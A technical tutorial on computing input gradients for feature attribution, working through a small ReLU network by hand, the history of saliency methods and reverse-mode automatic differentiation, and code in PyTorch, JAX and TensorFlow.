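# Computing input gradients for attribution with automatic differentiation

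## What an input gradient is

An input gradient is a list of numbers, one for each number in a neural network's input. Each entry is the rate at which one chosen output changes as that input number changes. Researchers and engineers compute it to find out which parts of an input a prediction depends on, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a prompt. The standard neural network libraries (PyTorch, JAX and TensorFlow) can already do this because training a network needs a closely related calculation. One backward pass, which runs from the output back to the input, gives the rates for all the input numbers at once. The result is easy to misread because a rate of change is a narrower concept than "importance".

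A neural network is a function from numbers to numbers. A 16-by-16 grey-scale image enters as 256 numbers, one brightness per pixel. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model replaces each token with a vector of real numbers called an embedding. The network then alternates between taking weighted sums, using weights learned in training, and passing those sums through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(a) = max(a, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. A classifier ends with one raw score, called a logit, for each class, and a language model ends with one logit for every token that could come next. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

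### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network has two inputs, two ReLU units and two logits, one for class A and one for class B.

```
a1 = x1 + 2·x2 − 1     h1 = ReLU(a1)     zA = 2·h1 − h2
a2 = x1 − x2           h2 = ReLU(a2)     zB = h1 + h2
```

At the input (2, 1), a1 is 3 and a2 is 1. Both are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged, and the logits are zA = 2·3 − 1 = 5 and zB = 3 + 1 = 4. Softmax gives class A a probability of about 0.73 and class B about 0.27.

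A partial derivative is the limit of the change in an output divided by the change in one input, as the input change shrinks towards zero and the other inputs stay fixed. The input gradient collects the partial derivatives of one output number with respect to every input, evaluated at one particular point. As long as both ReLUs pass their inputs on, zA equals 2·(x1 + 2·x2 − 1) − (x1 − x2), which simplifies to x1 + 5·x2 − 2, so its gradient at (2, 1) is (1, 5). Similarly, zB simplifies to 2·x1 + x2 − 1, so its gradient there is (2, 1). Thus zA responds mostly to x2, and zB mostly to x1.

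Stacking the gradients of all the outputs as rows gives the Jacobian, which for this network at (2, 1) is

| | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| zA | 1 | 5 |
| zB | 2 | 1 |

Inputs can also change together. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) calls the list of partial derivatives a "somewhat primitive" way to think of the gradient. It instead defines the gradient as the vector whose entries, when multiplied by the matching entries of any direction of movement and summed, give the output's rate of change in that direction. For zA and the direction (5, −1), the sum is 1·5 + 5·(−1) = 0, so a small move that way should leave zA unchanged, and at (2.05, 0.99) zA is still 5. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook by Blondel and Roulet, shows that the output increases fastest in the direction of the gradient itself.

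Training uses a different gradient of the same network. It holds the data fixed and differentiates the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are, with respect to the weights. Attribution holds the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the input, usually starting from the prediction instead of the loss, as *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) points out for saliency maps. In the example, x2 is multiplied by a weight of 2 inside a1. Raising that weight raises zA at a rate of 2·x2, which depends on the input and is 2 here. Raising x2 through the same connection raises zA at a rate of 2 times the weight, which is 4, and the remaining 1 in the gradient's 5 comes through a2.

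### The first-order estimate

What the gradient guarantees is an approximation for small steps, the first-order Taylor expansion. For an output f, an input x and a small change d,

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + gradient · d

where the dot stands for the multiply-and-add just described. Blondel and Roulet's textbook states the condition precisely: where f is differentiable, the error of the estimate, divided by the length of the step, goes to zero as the step does. For a curved function there is nearly always some error. Simone Scardapane's textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) works through f(x) = x² − 1.5x at x = 0.5. After a step of 0.01 the true value is −0.5049 and the estimate is −0.5050.

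A ReLU network behaves a little differently, because it consists of flat pieces joined at creases. Inside one piece the estimate is exact, and beyond a crease it can be badly off. Starting from (2, 1) and raising only x2:

| New input | zA, estimated | zA, actual | zB, estimated | zB, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1.01) | 5.05 | 5.05 | 4.01 | 4.01 |
| (2, 1.5) | 7.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| (2, 3) | 15 | 14 | 6 | 7 |

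At (2, 3), a2 is −1, so its ReLU outputs zero. Until x2 reaches 2, the decrease in h2 adds 1 to zA and subtracts 1 from zB for every unit increase in x2. Beyond that point, h2 stays at zero, so the slope of zA falls from 5 to 4 and the slope of zB rises from 1 to 2. These changes account for both errors in the last row.

In this network, any step from (2, 1) shorter than about 0.7 stays on the same flat piece. That distance comes from the formulas for a1 and a2. It cannot be found from the gradient (1, 5), which would be the same if the crease were a thousandth of a unit away. Someone who has only the gradient of a large network therefore can't tell how far from the input it stays accurate.

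People who compute input gradients usually want an attribution, a score for each input feature that is meant to express how much the feature mattered to one output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the task as sharing out credit or blame for a prediction. Credit is a different quantity from the gradient, which measures sensitivity, or how much the output changes for a very small change in an input. At (2, 1), zA rises by 1 per unit of x1. Contribution is how much of the output an input accounts for, compared with a stated alternative value of that input. If x1 is 0 instead of 2 and x2 stays the same, zA falls from 5 to 2, so x1 contributes 3 by that comparison.

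### From classifiers to language models

Statisticians and builders of expert systems studied how results respond to changes in data long before deep learning. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2010), Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues turned this idea into a general way of explaining single predictions. They took the gradient of the predicted class probability at one data point and called it an explanation vector. The sign of each entry shows whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the probability, and the size shows by how much. Most methods at the time instead ranked features by their usefulness over a whole dataset.

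Their most substantial test was in drug discovery. They trained a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical model whose probabilities have gradients with explicit formulas, to predict whether a chemical compound causes mutations. They trained it on 2,000 compounds, each described by counts of 142 molecular substructures, and computed explanation vectors for 4,512 others. Of the ten substructures already known to cause mutagenicity, nine had positive gradients overall, and all five known to counteract it had negative ones. The gradients for individual compounds also revealed an exception that a global ranking would hide. Epoxides tend to make a molecule mutagenic, but in steroids the gradient for epoxide was just below zero, and toxicologists had already established that steroids are immune to the effect.

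The agreement with chemistry is encouraging, but it is evidence about the classifier and the explanations together. An explanation vector reflects the model's behavior, so if the classifier had learned incorrect chemistry, its gradients would have accurately described that instead. Baehrens and colleagues also noted the limitation that the gradient is zero where the class probability peaks, even if one feature clearly determines the class.

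Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to deep image classifiers and credited Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique. They reasoned that if a class score is a weighted sum of pixels, the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network's class score is not a weighted sum, but near a given image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it as one, and the weights are the input gradient. They took the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel (for colour images, the largest across the colour channels) and displayed the result as an image called a saliency map. They interpreted bright pixels as those that need to change least to affect the class score most. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) counts this among the first attribution methods for deep networks.

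Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object. To test this, they used saliency maps to seed a colour-based segmentation of each image, drew a box around the largest region, and entered the boxes in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. They had trained their network on image labels alone, without object positions. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on positions, and 50.0% for the team's own fully supervised entry the year before. The gradients therefore carried information about where objects were, but did not outline them. The team added the segmentation step because they worried that a map might capture only the most distinctive part of an object.

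At almost the same time, Zeiler and Fergus took a different approach in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They covered up portions of an image and observed how the classifier's output changed. Covering a patch is a large change to the input, whereas a gradient describes the effect of a tiny one. Each patch also requires a separate run of the network.

A word can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel can, so Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, differentiated with respect to the word embeddings, which are real numbers. On the sentence "I hate the movie", three sentiment classifiers all showed high saliency at "hate" and little elsewhere. On "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest of the three, a standard recurrent network, showed saliency concentrated on the second clause. Yet that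 network rated the whole sentence very negative and the second clause on its own positive, so the first clause must have caused the negative rating even though it had almost no gradient. Li and colleagues concluded that first derivatives only roughly approximate what each word contributes.

By 2020, many researchers were explaining language models with attention weights, which set how strongly a model draws on each position in a text, instead of gradients. Bastings and Filippova (2020) argued against this in *The elephant in the interpretability room*. They observed that the usual aim is to tell a model's developer which input words were most relevant to a prediction, and that gradients reflect the whole computation from embeddings to output, while attention weights reflect one point in it. They also proposed using "sensitivity" for what plain gradients measure and "saliency" for a word's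 actual effect on the prediction. This usage has not become standard, and a "saliency map" in the image literature still typically shows sensitivity.

Debugging is the most practical current use. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that colours the sentences of a prompt by gradient-based scores. In its case study, a developer's prompt uses examples to teach a model to recommend dishes, but the model recommends quiche to a diner who cannot eat eggs. The colouring highlights one example in the prompt, about onion soup for someone who dislikes onions. The example's analysis is right, but its recommendation reads "You have to try it", probably because of a copying error. The developer corrects the line and runs the model again to check the fix. This check matters because Tenney and colleagues say that most such methods do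 not causally predict what a model will do, and offer them as heuristics for where to look.

More recent work applies the same calculation to larger models and more specific questions. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) score each token by the length of the gradient with respect to its embedding. In one example on LLaMA-3.2, they traced a prediction that a person is "liberal" to the token "Columbia" and a prediction of "conservative" to "the South", which they present as a possible sign of political bias. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the model's preference for the answer HIGH over LOW when it rates a patient's risk. It takes the gradient of that preference with respect to each token's internal representation at several depths in the network, then multiplies the gradient by the representation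 to get a signed score showing whether the token pushes the model toward HIGH or LOW. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses Integrated Gradients to average gradients along a path from a learned "no information" embedding to the actual token, so the scores are relative to a stated alternative input.

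## How reverse-mode automatic differentiation computes it

The gradient (1, 5) came from simplifying zA to x1 + 5·x2 − 2 by hand and reading off the coefficients. Nobody can do that for a network with billions of operations. Automatic differentiation gets the same numbers from the program that runs the network. As the program runs, a library records each elementary operation, such as an addition or a matrix multiplication. Each operation has a known derivative, and the chain rule combines these derivatives into the derivative of the whole program. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, stress that the method produces numbers for one input, not a formula. The numbers are exact apart from the computer's rounding.

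The record is the computation graph, whose nodes are the values that the program computed. An arrow runs from each value to every value that depends directly on it. PyTorch builds a new graph on every forward pass, which *Autograd mechanics*, the guide to its differentiation system, summarizes as "what you run is what you differentiate". The graph records only the operations that ran, so the code can use loops and if-statements.

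### Finite differences and symbolic differentiation

The simplest alternative, which needs no record, is to run the network, raise one input number by a small step, run the network again, and divide the change in the output by the step. For the small network, zA is 5 at (2, 1), 5.01 at (2.01, 1) and 5.05 at (2, 1.01), so three runs give the slopes 1 and 5.

These finite differences are exact only because zA is linear around (2, 1). The probability of class A is curved, and its true derivative with respect to x2 is 0.786. A step of 0.1 gives 0.711 and a step of 0.01 gives 0.779, since this truncation error shrinks roughly in proportion to the step. Stepping 0.1 in both directions and dividing the difference in probability by 0.2 gives 0.783, which is more accurate than the single step of 0.1 because the largest error terms cancel.

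Shrinking the step further eventually makes the answer worse, because the computer subtracts two nearly equal rounded numbers. In an example from JAX's *The Autodiff Cookbook*, the loss is about 2.97 and the step is 0.0001. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 2.97 are about 0.00000024 apart, so after dividing by the step, the estimate can only be a multiple of about 0.0024. It comes out as −0.6890, while automatic differentiation gives −0.6900.

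Baydin and colleagues think errors like these would be tolerable in deep learning. Their main objection to finite differences is that each input number needs an extra forward pass. A 16-by-16 image needs 257 forward passes, or 512 with steps in both directions. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* limits finite differences to two main uses, differentiating functions that have few inputs and hidden code, and testing whether gradient code is correct.

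Symbolic differentiation, which computer algebra systems such as Mathematica perform, turns the formula for a function into a formula for its derivative. The trouble is that the second formula can be far longer than the first. Baydin and colleagues illustrate this by repeatedly replacing x with 4x(1 − x). After three rounds, the simplified derivative is

64·(1 − 42x + 504x² − 2640x³ + 7040x⁴ − 9984x⁵ + 7168x⁶ − 2048x⁷)

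and each further round doubles the number of terms. Automatic differentiation keeps only the current value v and multiplies by the slope of one round, 4 − 8v. Starting from x = 0.2, the values entering the three rounds are 0.2, 0.64 and 0.9216, so the slopes are 2.4, −1.12 and −3.3728. Their product is 9.066, the same as the polynomial's value at 0.2, and a further round needs only one more slope.

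A symbolic system can avoid much of this growth by computing repeated sub-expressions once and reusing them, much as automatic differentiation does. But the symbolic system still needs a closed formula, and a program with loops and branches may not have a convenient one.

### The backward pass on the small network

The forward pass at (2, 1) records these values:

```
x1 = 2                       x2 = 1
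a1 = x1 + 2·x2 − 1 = 3       a2 = x1 − x2 = 1
h1 = ReLU(a1) = 3            h2 = ReLU(a2) = 1
zA = 2·h1 − h2 = 5           zB = h1 + h2 = 4
```

The backward pass then finds, for each value in the list, how fast zA would change if that value moved. Kakade, in *Auto-Differentiation and Computation Graphs*, a set of lecture notes, suggests imagining that the value has become a free variable, cut off from its own inputs, while everything after it still responds. A value v can affect zA only through the values computed directly from it, so the chain rule takes this form:

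derivative of zA with respect to v = sum over each c computed directly from v of (derivative of zA with respect to c) × (derivative of c with respect to v)

The pass starts at zA, whose derivative with respect to itself is 1, and works up the list.

| Value | Leads to zA through | Calculation | Derivative of zA |
|---|---|---|---|
| zA | | starting value | 1 |
| h1 | zA | 1·2 | 2 |
| h2 | zA | 1·(−1) | −1 |
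| a1 | h1 | 2·1 | 2 |
| a2 | h2 | (−1)·1 | −1 |
| x1 | a1 and a2 | 2·1 + (−1)·1 | 1 |
| x2 | a1 and a2 | 2·2 + (−1)·(−1) | 5 |

The last two rows are the input gradient, (1, 5). Each input feeds both ReLU units, so its derivative is the sum of two terms. For x2, the terms are 4 through a1 and 1 through a2. The derivative for x1 is small because its two terms, 2 and −1, partly cancel.

The reverse order matters because a value's derivative is complete only after it includes the contribution from every later value that uses it. Libraries start each derivative at zero and add the contributions as they arrive.

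Multiplying the derivatives along each route from an input to the output, then adding the products, gives the same answer. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, calls this Bauer's formula and points out that the computation it requires typically grows exponentially with the depth of the graph. With ten hidden layers of 100 units each, there are 100¹⁰ routes from one input to one output, but only about 90,000 connections. The backward pass uses each connection once. When it reaches a1, it has already combined all the routes from a1 to zA, however many there are, into the single number 2.

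### Seed vectors and vector-Jacobian products

That pass started with 1 at zA and, implicitly, 0 at zB. These starting weights on the outputs form the seed vector (1, 0). Any seed (s, t) gives the gradient of s·zA + t·zB, which is s times the Jacobian's first row plus t times its second. This weighted sum of rows is called a vector-Jacobian product.

The seed (1, −1) gives the gradient of zA − zB, the lead of class A over class B:

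```
h1:  1·2 + (−1)·1     =  1
h2:  1·(−1) + (−1)·1  = −2
a1:  1·1              =  1
a2:  (−2)·1           = −2
x1:  1·1 + (−2)·1     = −1
x2:  1·2 + (−2)·(−1)  =  4
```

The result is the zA row minus the zB row: (1, 5) − (2, 1) = (−1, 4). Raising x1 raises both logits, but it raises zB faster, so zA − zB falls.

The backward pass never needs the finished Jacobian. Each layer has a Jacobian of its own, and the network's Jacobian is their product. *MiniTensor* (2026), a paper on a small numerical library, gives the general form: the seed times the Jacobian of the last operation, times that of the operation before it, and so on back to the input. For the small network this is

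```
         zA, zB from h   h from a    a from x
(1, 0) · [ 2  −1 ]    ·  [ 1  0 ]  · [ 1   2 ]  =  (1, 5)
         [ 1   1 ]       [ 0  1 ]    [ 1  −1 ]
```

Multiplying from the left produces, in turn, (2, −1), (2, −1) and (1, 5), the derivatives with respect to h, a and x from the table above. Every intermediate result is a single row of numbers. Multiplying the matrices together first would give the same answer but would also compute the row for zB, which the seed then discards.

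*Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* explains that a backward pass with a single 1 in the seed computes one row of the Jacobian. Repeating this for each output gives the full Jacobian. The forward pass only has to run once, since every seed can use the same stored values.

### The rule for each operation

A library therefore needs, for each elementary operation, a rule that takes the derivative with respect to the operation's output and returns the derivatives with respect to its inputs. With g standing for the incoming derivative, the rules for three common operations are:

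| Operation | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | y = W·x | x receives Wᵀ·g; W receives g·xᵀ |
| ReLU | h = max(a, 0) | a receives g if a > 0, and 0 if a < 0 |
| Softmax | p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_r exp(z_r) | z_j receives p_j·(g_j − Σ_k p_k·g_k) |

Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. The forward pass computes output i by summing the inputs weighted by row i of W, and the backward pass computes the derivative for input j by summing the incoming derivatives weighted by column j. The first layer of the small network has W with rows (1, 2) and (1, −1), so g = (2, −1) becomes 1·2 + 1·(−1) = 1 for x1 and 2·2 + (−1)·(−1) = 5 for x2. The constant −1 in a1 drops out because it does not depend on the input. An input gradient needs only the rule for x because the weights are fixed, and the rule for W is used in training.

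ReLU passes the incoming derivative back unchanged where its input is positive and replaces it with 0 where its input is negative. At (2, 3), where a2 is −1, the derivative at h2 is still −1, but the derivative at a2 is 0. Only the path through a1 contributes, so the gradient becomes (2, 4). ReLU's slope is undefined at exactly zero, so libraries pick a value by convention. For other functions that act on each number separately, the backward pass likewise multiplies the incoming derivative by the function's slope at that number.

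Softmax is less simple because every probability depends on every logit through the shared sum. *FlashBoB* (2026), a paper about differentiating the attention calculation in language models, derives the softmax derivatives from the quotient rule. The derivative of probability k with respect to logit j is p_k·(1 − p_j) if k = j and −p_k·p_j otherwise. Multiplying each by the incoming derivative g_k and adding over k gives the formula in the table. The sum Σ_k p_k·g_k is the same for every j, so a program computes it once and never builds the full matrix of softmax derivatives.

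For the probability of class A, g is (1, 0) and the shared sum is 0.731. Logit zA receives 0.731·(1 − 0.731) = 0.197, and zB receives 0.269·(0 − 0.731) = −0.197. These two numbers are the seed for the rest of the network. Since (0.197, −0.197) is 0.197 times (1, −1), the input gradient is 0.197 times (−1, 4), or (−0.197, 0.786). The finite differences were approaching the second component, 0.786.

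Library writers choose which operations count as elementary. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* gives the example of log-sum-exp, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. A library could build it from three simpler operations, but most supply a single rule for it, partly because that is numerically safer. Users can also write their own rules. PyTorch's *Automatic differentiation package* recommends testing them with the gradcheck function, since a mistake in a rule can produce a plausible gradient without an error message.

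### What the forward pass must store

Several of these rules use values from the forward pass. The rule for ReLU depends on which inputs were positive, and the rule for softmax uses the output probabilities. PyTorch's documentation gives the exponential function as an example. Because this function is its own derivative, the forward step saves its output, and the backward step multiplies the incoming derivative by that output. For x², the forward step saves the input instead, because the derivative is 2x.

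For the small network, the backward pass needs only the weights and the fact that a1 and a2 were both positive. The weights alone don't determine the gradient, which is (2, 4) at the input (2, 3) even though the weights are the same there. A backward pass is therefore valid only for the input whose forward pass produced the stored values.

Training has to store more than an input gradient requires, because the derivative with respect to W uses x, the input to the layer. The derivative with respect to one factor of a product is computed by multiplying the incoming derivative by the other factor. An input gradient therefore doesn't need x where the layer multiplies it by a fixed weight matrix. The attention layers of a language model multiply two matrices that both depend on the text, so both must be available to compute the input gradient.

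The backward pass uses the stored values in the reverse of the order in which the forward pass produced them. Griewank describes the simplest arrangement as a stack, where the last value in is the first one out. The stack grows with the number of operations, but a program can save memory by discarding some values and recomputing them later.

### Forward mode

The chain rule also works from the input towards the output. Forward mode starts with a direction of movement in the input and carries a rate of change alongside every value as the network runs. For the direction (1, 0), in which only x1 increases:

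```
a1 changes at 1       a2 changes at 1
h1 changes at 1       h2 changes at 1
zA changes at 2·1 − 1 = 1       zB changes at 1 + 1 = 2
```

The result (1, 2) is the x1 column of the Jacobian. In the direction (0, 1), a1 changes at a rate of 2 and a2 at a rate of −1, which gives (5, 1), the x2 column. In general, forward mode computes a Jacobian-vector product, the sum of the Jacobian's columns weighted by the direction's entries. The direction (5, −1), which left zA unchanged earlier, gives (0, 9), so zB rises at a rate of 9.

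| Pass | Starts from | Result at (2, 1) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | seed (1, 0) | (1, 5) | effect of both inputs on zA |
| Reverse | seed (0, 1) | (2, 1) | effect of both inputs on zB |
| Forward | direction (1, 0) | (1, 2) | effect of x1 on both logits |
| Forward | direction (0, 1) | (5, 1) | effect of x2 on both logits |

Getting (1, 5) by forward mode takes two passes, one for the 1 and one for the 5, and each also computes an unneeded derivative of zB. Reverse mode gets both numbers in one pass. This hardly matters with two inputs, but a prompt of 1,000 tokens with 4,096 numbers in each embedding has about 4.1 million input numbers, and forward mode would need a pass for each. Reverse mode would still need only one, because there is still only one output of interest.

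Forward mode does have an advantage in memory because it uses each value as soon as the network computes it. As JAX's documentation explains, its memory use therefore does not grow with the depth of the computation. A few forward passes can use this advantage to estimate the gradient. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* describes a method that chooses a random direction, computes the output's rate of change along it, and multiplies the direction by that rate. Averaged over many random directions, the result approaches the gradient. For zA, the direction (1, 1) has a rate of 6 and gives (6, 6), while (1, −1) has a rate of −4 and gives (−4, 4). Their average happens to equal the gradient, (1, 5), but each estimate is inaccurate on its own, and the estimates vary more as the number of inputs grows.

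### Linnainmaa and backpropagation

Reverse mode began as a way to study rounding errors. Seppo Linnainmaa told Griewank that he had the idea in 1970, when he was a student at the University of Helsinki. His master's thesis that year was about how the small errors made at each step of a computation add up in the final result. To first order, each error changes the result by the error multiplied by the derivative of the result with respect to the value where the error occurred. The backward pass computes these derivatives. In the small network, an error of 0.001 in a1 would change zA by 0.002, and the same error in a2 would change it by −0.001.

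Linnainmaa published some of this in English only in 1976 and did not promote it as an efficient way to compute gradients. Griewank reports that the method drew little response until the late 1980s. He also credits Ostrowski with using it in models of chemical processes about five years before Linnainmaa. Several others found it independently. In 1980, Bert Speelpenning wrote the first truly automatic version, a program that took code in a general-purpose language and produced the derivative code. Griewank rediscovered the method in 1987, after a colleague, Jorge Moré, asked for an example of a function whose gradient could not be computed with about as much computation as the function itself.

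Neural network researchers discovered the same method independently and named it backpropagation. According to Baydin and colleagues, it had been discovered several times before Rumelhart and others made it famous in 1986. They treat backpropagation as a special case of reverse mode, as does *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026).

Training and attribution share most of the backward pass. If class A is the right answer for the input (2, 1) and the loss is the usual negative logarithm of class A's probability, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits are (−0.27, 0.27). The network's backward pass continues from there as it would from any other seed. At each layer, it computes the gradient for that layer's weights and passes a derivative back to the layer below. Continuing to the input gives the gradient of the loss with respect to x1 and x2, (0.27, −1.08), which training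 doesn't use.

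## Getting the gradient of a chosen input in PyTorch, JAX and TensorFlow

Because training has no use for the input gradient, none of the three libraries computes it unless the user asks. The request has to name an input and one output number. In PyTorch, the small network and the gradient of zA look like this:

```python
import torch

W1 = torch.tensor([[1., 2.], [1., -1.]])
b1 = torch.tensor([-1., 0.])
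W2 = torch.tensor([[2., -1.], [1., 1.]])

def net(x):
    h = torch.relu(W1 @ x + b1)
    return W2 @ h                        # zA and zB

x = torch.tensor([2., 1.], requires_grad=True)
z = net(x)                               # [5., 4.]
(g,) = torch.autograd.grad(z[0], x)      # [1., 5.]
```

Setting `requires_grad=True` on the input tensor `x` makes PyTorch record every operation that depends on it. The flag has to be set before the forward pass, because PyTorch can't reconstruct the graph afterwards. `torch.autograd.grad` returns a tuple with one gradient for each input requested.

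In JAX, `jax.grad` takes a function and returns a second function that computes its gradient. The `argnums` parameter gives the position of the argument to differentiate with respect to, so the array itself doesn't need a flag.

```python
import jax
import jax.numpy as jnp

params = (jnp.array([[1., 2.], [1., -1.]]),
          jnp.array([-1., 0.]),
          jnp.array([[2., -1.], [1., 1.]]))

def net(params, x):
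    W1, b1, W2 = params
    return W2 @ jax.nn.relu(W1 @ x + b1)

def zA(params, x):
    return net(params, x)[0]

x = jnp.array([2., 1.])
g = jax.grad(zA, argnums=1)(params, x)   # [1., 5.]
```

The positions in `argnums` start at zero, and the default is 0. Since JAX models usually take their weights as the first argument, leaving out `argnums` gives the gradients for the weights. JAX raises no error, but the result has the shape of the weights instead of the input.

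TensorFlow records operations on a tape while the code runs inside a `with` block. The tape tracks trainable variables automatically, but an input is usually a constant, so the code has to call `watch` on it.

```python
import tensorflow as tf

W1 = tf.constant([[1., 2.], [1., -1.]])
b1 = tf.constant([-1., 0.])
W2 = tf.constant([[2., -1.], [1., 1.]])

x = tf.constant([2., 1.])
with tf.GradientTape() as tape:
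    tape.watch(x)
    h = tf.nn.relu(tf.linalg.matvec(W1, x) + b1)
    z = tf.linalg.matvec(W2, h)
    zA = z[0]
g = tape.gradient(zA, x)                 # [1., 5.]
```

Without `watch`, the result is `None`. It is also `None` if `zA = z[0]` comes after the block, because the tape has to record the indexing operation.

### Outputs with more than one number

A gradient belongs to one output number, but z holds two, so a backward pass from z needs a seed vector to weight them. Calling `torch.autograd.grad(z, x)` without one raises an error. The seed goes into `grad_outputs`, which the documentation of PyTorch's *torch.autograd.grad* describes as the vector in the vector-Jacobian product:

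```python
z = net(x)
torch.autograd.grad(z, x, grad_outputs=torch.tensor([1., -1.]))   # [-1., 4.]
```

This is the gradient of class A's lead over class B. JAX's `jax.grad` also raises an error for a non-scalar output, and `jax.vjp` is the version that takes a seed. It runs the forward pass and returns the output together with a function for the backward pass:

```python
z, backward = jax.vjp(lambda x: net(params, x), x)
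(g,) = backward(jnp.array([1., -1.]))    # [-1., 4.]
```

Calling `backward` again with the seeds (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives the rows of the Jacobian without another forward pass. PyTorch frees the stored values after one backward pass, so a second call on the same z fails unless the first call used `retain_graph=True`. A TensorFlow tape also allows only one gradient call unless it was created with `persistent=True`.

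TensorFlow accepts a non-scalar output without raising an error. `tape.gradient(z, x)` uses a seed of ones by default and returns (3, 6), the gradient of zA + zB. Users can supply a different seed through `output_gradients`. JAX's documentation shows how to reproduce TensorFlow's default with `jax.vjp`. If the output is a full set of softmax probabilities, forgetting to select one gives zeros everywhere, apart from rounding, because the probabilities always add up to 1. Summing outputs is useful for a batch of independent examples, where it gives each example its own gradient.

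### Leaf tensors, .grad and frozen weights

Much PyTorch code uses an older pattern taken from training, calling `z[0].backward()` and then reading the gradient from `x.grad`. This works only if x is a leaf tensor, one that no recorded operation produced. Weights are leaves, and so are inputs that the user creates directly. The backward pass also computes gradients for intermediate tensors such as h, but discards them after using them to compute the gradients of earlier tensors.

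An input can stop being a leaf by accident:

```python
x = torch.tensor([2., 1.], requires_grad=True).to("cuda")
```

If `x` already has `requires_grad` set, running `x = x.to("cuda")` makes `x` refer to the GPU copy, which is not a leaf because PyTorch recorded the `.to` operation. The leaf is the original tensor, which no longer has a name, so `x.grad` is `None` after `backward()`. Reshaping an image or adding a batch dimension after setting the flag causes the same problem. Calling `x.requires_grad_()` after all of these steps avoids it.

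`torch.autograd.grad` avoids this problem because it accepts non-leaf tensors. It also returns the gradient without changing `.grad`, whereas `backward()` adds to whatever `.grad` already contains. Training relies on that addition to combine several batches before updating the weights, but attribution rarely needs it.

`backward()` also fills in `.grad` for every weight, because model parameters have `requires_grad=True` by default. Calling `model.requires_grad_(False)` freezes them. The gradient still reaches the input, because PyTorch records an operation if any tensor entering it requires a gradient. In the first code example, the weights are tensors without the flag, and the gradient still reaches x. `torch.autograd.grad(z[0], x)` skips the weight gradients even without freezing, but freezing also saves memory during the forward pass.

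JAX differentiates only with respect to the arguments selected by `argnums`, so there is no need to freeze the weights. In TensorFlow, `tf.GradientTape(watch_accessed_variables=False)` stops the tape from automatically tracking the weights.

### The gradient at an inner activation

Attribution sometimes requires the gradient with respect to a value inside the network, such as h. If h is stored in a variable, `torch.autograd.grad(z[0], (h, x))` returns the gradients of `z[0]` with respect to h and x. With `backward()`, the code must call `h.retain_grad()` first. `h.grad` then contains (2, −1), the values from the table of the backward pass.

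In a ready-made model, the user usually has no variable that refers to h. A forward hook is a function that PyTorch calls each time a chosen module produces its output, so it can save a reference to that tensor. The following code rebuilds the small network with PyTorch's built-in modules and uses a hook to save the output of the ReLU layer.

```python
model = torch.nn.Sequential(
    torch.nn.Linear(2, 2), torch.nn.ReLU(), torch.nn.Linear(2, 2, bias=False))
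with torch.no_grad():
    model[0].weight.copy_(W1)
    model[0].bias.copy_(b1)
    model[2].weight.copy_(W2)
model.requires_grad_(False).eval()

kept = {}
def keep(module, args, output):
    kept["h"] = output

handle = model[1].register_forward_hook(keep)
x = torch.tensor([2., 1.], requires_grad=True)
z = model(x)
handle.remove()
g_h, g_x = torch.autograd.grad(z[0], (kept["h"], x))   # [2., -1.] and [1., 5.]
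```

The hook must store the tensor itself, since a detached copy is not part of the graph. If only the gradient of h is needed, the hook can instead store and return `output.detach().requires_grad_()`. The later layers then start from a new leaf, so the backward pass stops there instead of continuing to x.

`h.register_hook(f)` adds a hook that calls `f` with the gradient when the backward pass reaches `h`. If `f` returns a different value, the pass continues with that value, so a hook meant only for inspection should return nothing.

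In TensorFlow, `tape.gradient(zA, [x, h])` works directly, because the tape has recorded h. JAX has no hooks, but adding an array of zeros at the right place does the same job:

```python
def zA_shifted(d):
    W1, b1, W2 = params
    h = jax.nn.relu(W1 @ x + b1) + d
    return (W2 @ h)[0]

jax.grad(zA_shifted)(jnp.zeros(2))       # [2., -1.]
```

### Wrong gradients without a warning

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random selection of activations to zero and scales up the rest. With a dropout rate of one half on h, each hidden unit is either zero or doubled, and zA has one of four gradients at (2, 1):

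| Units kept | Gradient of zA |
|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | (2, 10) |
| h1 only | (4, 8) |
| h2 only | (−2, 2) |
| neither | (0, 0) |

The average of the four is (1, 5), but no single run gives it. In a network with further non-linear layers after the dropout, even the average is usually wrong. Calling `model.eval()` fixes this by turning off dropout. It also makes batch normalisation use its stored statistics. In training mode, batch normalisation makes one example's gradient depend on the other examples in the batch.

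`eval()` affects only modules that check the mode. PyTorch's `torch.nn.functional.scaled_dot_product_attention`, which many language models use for attention, applies whatever dropout rate it receives regardless of mode, according to its documentation. A module that calls it therefore has to pass a rate of 0.0 when not training. Running the same input twice and comparing the gradients is a quick test for active dropout, although some GPU routines produce tiny differences even without it.

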